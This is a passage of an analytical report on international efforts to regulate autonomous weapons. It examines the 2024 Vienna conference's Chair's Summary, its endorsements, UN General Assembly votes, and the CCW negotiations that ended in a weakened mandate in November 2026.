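The Summary's central political claim is that there is "strong convergence" on explicitly prohibiting autonomous weapons that are ethically unacceptable or cannot be used in accordance with international law. This sentence reports opinion without identifying who agreed. The chair then recommends that states appropriately regulate all other autonomous weapons.

Part of the convergence was real, since it included the expert group's 2023 agreement on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. But agreeing to ban what is "ethically unacceptable" is easy when no one has to define the term. Support was lower for more definite proposals. Automated Decision Research found that 47 of the 58 submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation, while 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument.

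China objected in its submission that general prohibitions could undermine states' legitimate defence, and the Summary's vagueness gives that worry some basis. Several governments replied to the related complaint about definitions that negotiators could settle them while drafting the specific prohibitions, but until then a navy would not know whether its missile defences would be prohibited.

The Summary ends by affirming "our strong commitment" to work urgently for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". The word "our" is ambiguous. Elsewhere in the text, "we" sometimes means humanity, as in the statement that we have a responsibility to act, but it can only mean Austria where "we" invite states to associate themselves with the Summary. The chair had said it did not speak for other governments, so on 30 April the commitment was Austria's alone. Other states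 took it on as a political promise when they endorsed the text.

The delegates did not jointly affirm anything, and those attending included Russia and the United States. Campaigners read more into the summary than that. Stop Killer Robots announced that the conference had affirmed a commitment to new international law, and took the wide attendance as clear evidence of a growing consensus for binding rules. Human Rights Watch quoted the summary in support of its call for negotiations, and Steve Goose, its arms campaigns director, said that support was reaching unprecedented levels. In *Arms Control Today*, Klare reported more cautiously that there was strong support for regulation but no conclusion on exactly how to regulate.

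The word "instrument" is also somewhat ambiguous. A "legal instrument" would ordinarily be a treaty or a protocol, and the phrase is narrower than the Geneva mandate, which leaves the nature of the instrument open. But the Summary never uses the word "binding", even when describing the joint appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric, who had asked for a "legally binding instrument". The 33 governments that issued the Belén Communiqué in 2023 had already used the stronger wording.

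Austria was more specific in the submission it made in its own name.

| | Chair's Summary | Austria's own submission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | "International legal instrument" | Legally binding instrument |
| Deadline | Mentions 2026 as the date in the joint appeal | Adopts 2026 as an "appropriate target date" |
| What to prohibit | Weapons that are ethically unacceptable or that nobody can use lawfully | Weapons with effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and some weapons that target people |
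| Human control | Understanding of the weapon, its context and its likely effects | The same, with possible limits on time, area, number of attacks and types of target, and continuing review |
| Definition | Austria's wording, without "lethal" | The same wording, with reasons for dropping "lethal" |
| Forum for negotiations | None named | None named |

Austria probably kept its own demands out of the Summary so that more governments could endorse it. As a result, the text is of limited use to anyone drafting a treaty. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a newsletter article in favour of a treaty, said the Summary set out the key parameters of a treaty's purpose and substance. That is a fair description of its treatment of purpose, but a drafter would learn more about the substance from Austria's submission. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon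 Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), advised states that want an instrument to build on the Geneva expert group's draft text, whichever forum they prefer.

### The endorsements

The UN report, which reproduced submissions received by 25 May 2024, names 20 states, including Austria, that had associated themselves with the Summary "thus far". Three months after the conference, the newsletter article counted 30, and Automated Decision Research counted 32 in August. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the latest figure, 40, and refers readers to a list on the Austrian Foreign Ministry's website.

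Eleven of the first 20 states to endorse the Summary are in Europe or the Caucasus: Albania, Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Georgia, Hungary, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Moldova and San Marino. The others are Chile, Costa Rica and Peru in Latin America, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar and Malawi in Africa, and Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Sri Lanka. None is an Arab, Caribbean or nuclear-armed state. Albania, Belgium and Hungary belong to NATO. New Zealand endorsed the Summary later. Russia and the United States could hardly have endorsed it without reversing their opposition to new binding rules.

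Forty endorsements are little more than a quarter of the 144 states that attended. Other texts drew more support. In September 2024, 63 countries adopted a non-binding document on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul, though China, India and Israel declined, according to Palayer and Bruun. Austria's 2014 pledge on nuclear weapons had won the support of 127 states.

Opposition to a treaty explains only part of the gap. Australia did not want one, and Canada told the Secretary-General it was unclear what gaps in the law a new instrument would fill. But Stop Killer Robots counts more than 120 states that have publicly supported a treaty, so at least 80 of them had not endorsed the Summary. Many of Austria's partners were also slow to endorse it. Only 10 of the 27 governments that first sponsored Austria's 2023 resolution were among the first 20 endorsers, and Costa Rica was the only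 one of the five regional conference hosts in that group.

A preference for the Geneva talks also explains little about who endorsed the Summary. The Summary describes those talks as valuable and does not propose to replace them, so a government could endorse it and still want to negotiate in Geneva. Chile endorsed it while considering the CCW the most appropriate framework and supporting an additional protocol. Bulgaria, which was also ready to negotiate a protocol there, was not among the first 20 endorsers. It was chairing the CCW that year and may have wanted to stay neutral.

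The Summary invites states to associate themselves with the whole text, although Article 36 described the invitation as one to endorse its "key points". A government that wanted a treaty might still have hesitated over particular passages, such as the sentence on targeting people or the claim that delegating decisions about life and death to machines challenges the UN Charter. It could not ask for changes, because the procedure gave states neither a part in the drafting nor a veto.

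Perhaps the main reason is that endorsement offered governments little. It gave them no seat in a negotiation, and many had already signed up to stronger demands at the regional conferences. The Philippines and Sierra Leone, for example, were among 14 governments behind a separate joint submission in the same UN report, and only four of the 14 were also on the early list of endorsers. Stop Killer Robots ran a concerted campaign to get governments to send their views to the Secretary-General. The Summary gained eight endorsements in about ten months after August 2024, so governments seem to have treated endorsement as a low priority rather than resisted it.

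The count is therefore a poor measure of support for a treaty. Blanchard and Goussac confidentially interviewed officials from all the UN's regional groups and found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely mention in the public debate. As a result, the debate can look like a simple choice for or against a binding instrument when it is not.

At the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in October 2024, states and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies could sign a pledge that repeats the Summary's closing commitment almost word for word. The pledge makes clear whose commitment it is, since "each signing State and National Society" makes it. It also adds a call, missing from the Summary's last sentence, to prohibit weapons that people cannot use lawfully and under meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. It still does not include the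 word "binding" or specify a date or a single forum, and its measure of progress is the meetings that signatories attend or organise and the initiatives they launch or support.

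## What followed: the General Assembly and the Geneva talks, May 2024 to November 2026

The conference fed into the Secretary-General's report, as Austria had wanted. António Guterres published the report, A/79/88, in July 2024. Its annexes contain 43 submissions by individual states, two joint submissions and one from the European Union. Sixty states took part in at least one of these, not counting EU members represented only by the Union. Others wrote after the 25 May deadline, which probably explains why Automated Decision Research counted 58 submissions.

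All five permanent members of the Security Council sent their views, as did India and Israel, which had not made statements in Vienna. Of the 43 individual submissions, 18 came from Europe and only three from Africa (Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone). No member of the Caribbean Community appears in the annex, although the organisation had adopted a declaration on the subject the year before. Civil society groups sent 28 submissions. The Assembly had also invited industry to contribute, but the list contains no arms or technology company.

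In the report's summary of states' views, the elements of human control include the ability to interrupt a weapon or change its mission, and limits on its targets, area and operating time. But one view was that no single standard of control would be appropriate. Several states wanted to exclude certain missile defences from the category of autonomous weapons, arguing that they are defensive and that their algorithms are deterministic, meaning the same input always leads to the same response. That would exclude the ship's gun. The exclusion would have to rest mainly on the defensive purpose, though, since a Harpy that compares radar signals with a stored list could be just as deterministic.

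In his own conclusions, Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. He also called the autonomous targeting of people by machines a moral line that must not be crossed. This was much firmer than the Chair's Summary, which had only called the practice a pressing ethical issue.

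### New York: the resolutions and the consultations

Austria and its partners returned to the General Assembly each autumn. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution mentioned the Vienna conference and set up two days of informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members.

Officials from 96 states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, fewer than the 144 represented in Vienna. They discussed the Secretary-General's report but did not negotiate a text. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva expert group, defended its work and pointed out that it had a three-year mandate for the first time, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The consultations let states outside the CCW give their views, but two days of informal talks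 were very unlikely to become the rival process that Russia and India had feared.

The next two resolutions dealt more directly with negotiations. According to the United Nations, the 2025 draft had 21 initial sponsors, including Austria, compared with 27 in 2023. In that text, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), it asked them to "advance to negotiations". Løvold writes a newsletter on the laws of war and favours a treaty.

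The votes in the First Committee were as follows:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the Geneva elements, with a view to negotiation |
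| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

Support barely changed even though the requests became stronger, which was a gain for the sponsors. But they lost the support of the United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution. The US government had changed in January 2025, and the 2025 text was the first to point towards negotiations, so it is unclear from the vote alone which mattered more. Israel moved from abstaining in 2023 to voting against. India, Mali and Niger stopped voting against after 2023.

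By October 2026, campaigners counted about 130 countries as supporters of a treaty. That count is a better measure of support than the 163 votes for the resolution, which called for "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye did not vote against the resolution, yet three weeks later diplomats counted all four among the states resisting binding rules.

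The resolutions of 2025 and 2026 also left the next step to the CCW. In September 2026, six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and others sponsored a forum in New York. Ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations to begin at the CCW's review conference in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). For two and a half years after the Vienna conference, Austria mostly used the Assembly to put pressure on the Geneva talks, which opponents had accused it of undermining.

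### Geneva: the expert group's draft

In August 2024, at the session whose record cites the Chair's Summary, in den Bosch proposed a "rolling text", a draft of possible rules that he would revise during the talks. In September 2026, he described its history to the committee preparing the review conference, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes that session. The first version combined proposals that states had made in Geneva, so Vienna could have influenced its content only indirectly.

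The draft gave states that wanted a treaty a specific text to support. In September 2025 delegations were still arguing about the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Two months later, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted a working paper, published by the United Nations (2025), on behalf of 44 states. The 44 included Austria and Pakistan but also France, Germany and Italy, which shows how many governments wanted to keep the matter in the CCW.

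By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Those 66 were a bare majority of the convention's 128 parties, and under Article 8 a majority can call a conference to consider a new protocol. This offers a way around a blocked annual meeting, but the parties would still have to agree on how the conference takes decisions, and Russia could insist on the usual practice of consensus.

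By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a characterisation of the weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to Austria's wording, though it keeps the word "lethal". But the text states at the start that there is no consensus on any part until there is consensus on the whole. Any government could therefore still demand, in the last week of talks, the removal of a paragraph it had accepted for months.

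The Geneva group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. US and Russian delegates had removed several safeguards from the draft, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute", and that the result was well below its expectations. It still regarded the agreed elements as a solid basis for a treaty.

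The report's prohibitions fall short of Austria's two-tier approach. In den Bosch described this part of the report as an affirmation that humanitarian law applies, together with related prohibitions and regulations. Austria also wanted to prohibit some weapons because they violate human dignity or the public conscience. The report gives little support for such a ban because it is based on humanitarian law and its provisions on ethics were removed.

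The report is closer to Austria's position on human control. It requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. People must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, a requirement the Vienna Summary had also included. The report also contains measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". That description is generous because the text's legal status remained open, but the group had produced only 11 general principles in 2019.

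In September the parties still disagreed about what to do with these elements. Russia welcomed the report, saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, which would remove most of the content of a common standard. Later in the session, Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing and called on the review conference to open negotiations on a protocol.

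### Before the review conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a sixth protocol to the CCW. Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that they wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The proposal contained no specific prohibitions. It would base the talks on the expert group's elements, as the SIPRI researchers had advised in 2025.

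Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, put forward a slower version on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Norway wanted a strong mandate covering prohibitions and regulations, and Egypt insisted on a fixed deadline. Stop Killer Robots called any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources" and told governments to reject it.

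The war in Ukraine had made regulating autonomous weapons more urgent. In Vienna, Spoljaric had called allegations about such weapons hard to verify, but by August 2026 the press was reporting civilian deaths linked to them in Ukraine. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In the week before the conference, Russia opened a different dispute at two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war. It refused to accept either agenda unless observer organisations spoke only in one segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also insisted that the whole segment stop if any party complained of a breach. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that both meetings ended without an agenda.

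The rule was aimed at the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. But it would also have applied to the ICRC and civil society groups. Ireland called it "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States and the United Kingdom also objected. The CCW cannot settle even procedural disputes like this by majority vote.

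### The review conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda on the first morning, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegations then continued informally to get around the veto, but Russia kept observers out. The ICRC had to make its case from outside, and in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued on the third day, it warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

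A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the faster one-year schedule. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States instead proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules.

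France and Germany took positions in between. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both had been among the 44 states behind the 2025 working paper, but their readiness to negotiate on the group's text evidently did not mean they would insist on a treaty. Germany's position confirmed the earlier doubts about its place among the supporters in Vienna.

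Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the text changed:

- By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol would be under a convention that is itself a framework.
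- During the night, the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one without that presumption.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to the verb and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
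- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Negotiators announced the agreement at 4:30. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons under humanitarian law and report back in 2028. The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be binding.

Løvold's title blames Russia and the United States equally, but the details suggest that Russia was more responsible. The United States had helped weaken the text all week, but Russia made the final objections to particular words. Delegates heard that the Russian head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, better arguments in Geneva could not have changed the result that night.

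Austria, Ireland, Brazil and Belgium, which supported a treaty, also softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, as Stanciuc reported. Refusing the deal would have been a serious risk, since the group's mandate was ending and Geneva might have been left with no process. But refusing would also have weakened the main argument against negotiating elsewhere, that the CCW is already dealing with the subject. Russia had called the convention the best possible platform for it, so Russia too had something to lose from a collapse, and the treaty's supporters may have had more leverage than they used.

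### What the mandate is worth

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, presented the result as the launch of work on an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that he told AFP the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can permit but regulate. That is recognisably the two-tier approach, but the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared from the text an hour before the deal, so the group can take this approach but doesn't have to.

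Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set no clear path towards a binding instrument. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing at a time when the technology was "racing ahead". The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. On 24 November, Spoljaric argued to the Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

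The new mandate is a small advance on the old one. Since 2023 the group had been formulating "a set of elements of an instrument". It is now supposed to produce the instrument itself, and has a date for its report. Russia or the United States can still block agreement on any sentence of the instrument, and either can later refuse to make the result binding. The supporters missed the 2026 target that Guterres, Spoljaric and Austria had set.

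Calls to leave the CCW began before the conference failed. On 14 November Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process", with the anti-personnel mine treaty as one of its models. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

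A process outside the CCW would need governments willing to lead it. The obvious candidates are the seven that proposed the protocol, but they have just accepted a mandate that runs until 2028. If they start a separate negotiation before then, Russia and the United States will accuse them of abandoning an agreement they joined, but waiting means two more years under the consensus rule while armies buy and use the weapons.
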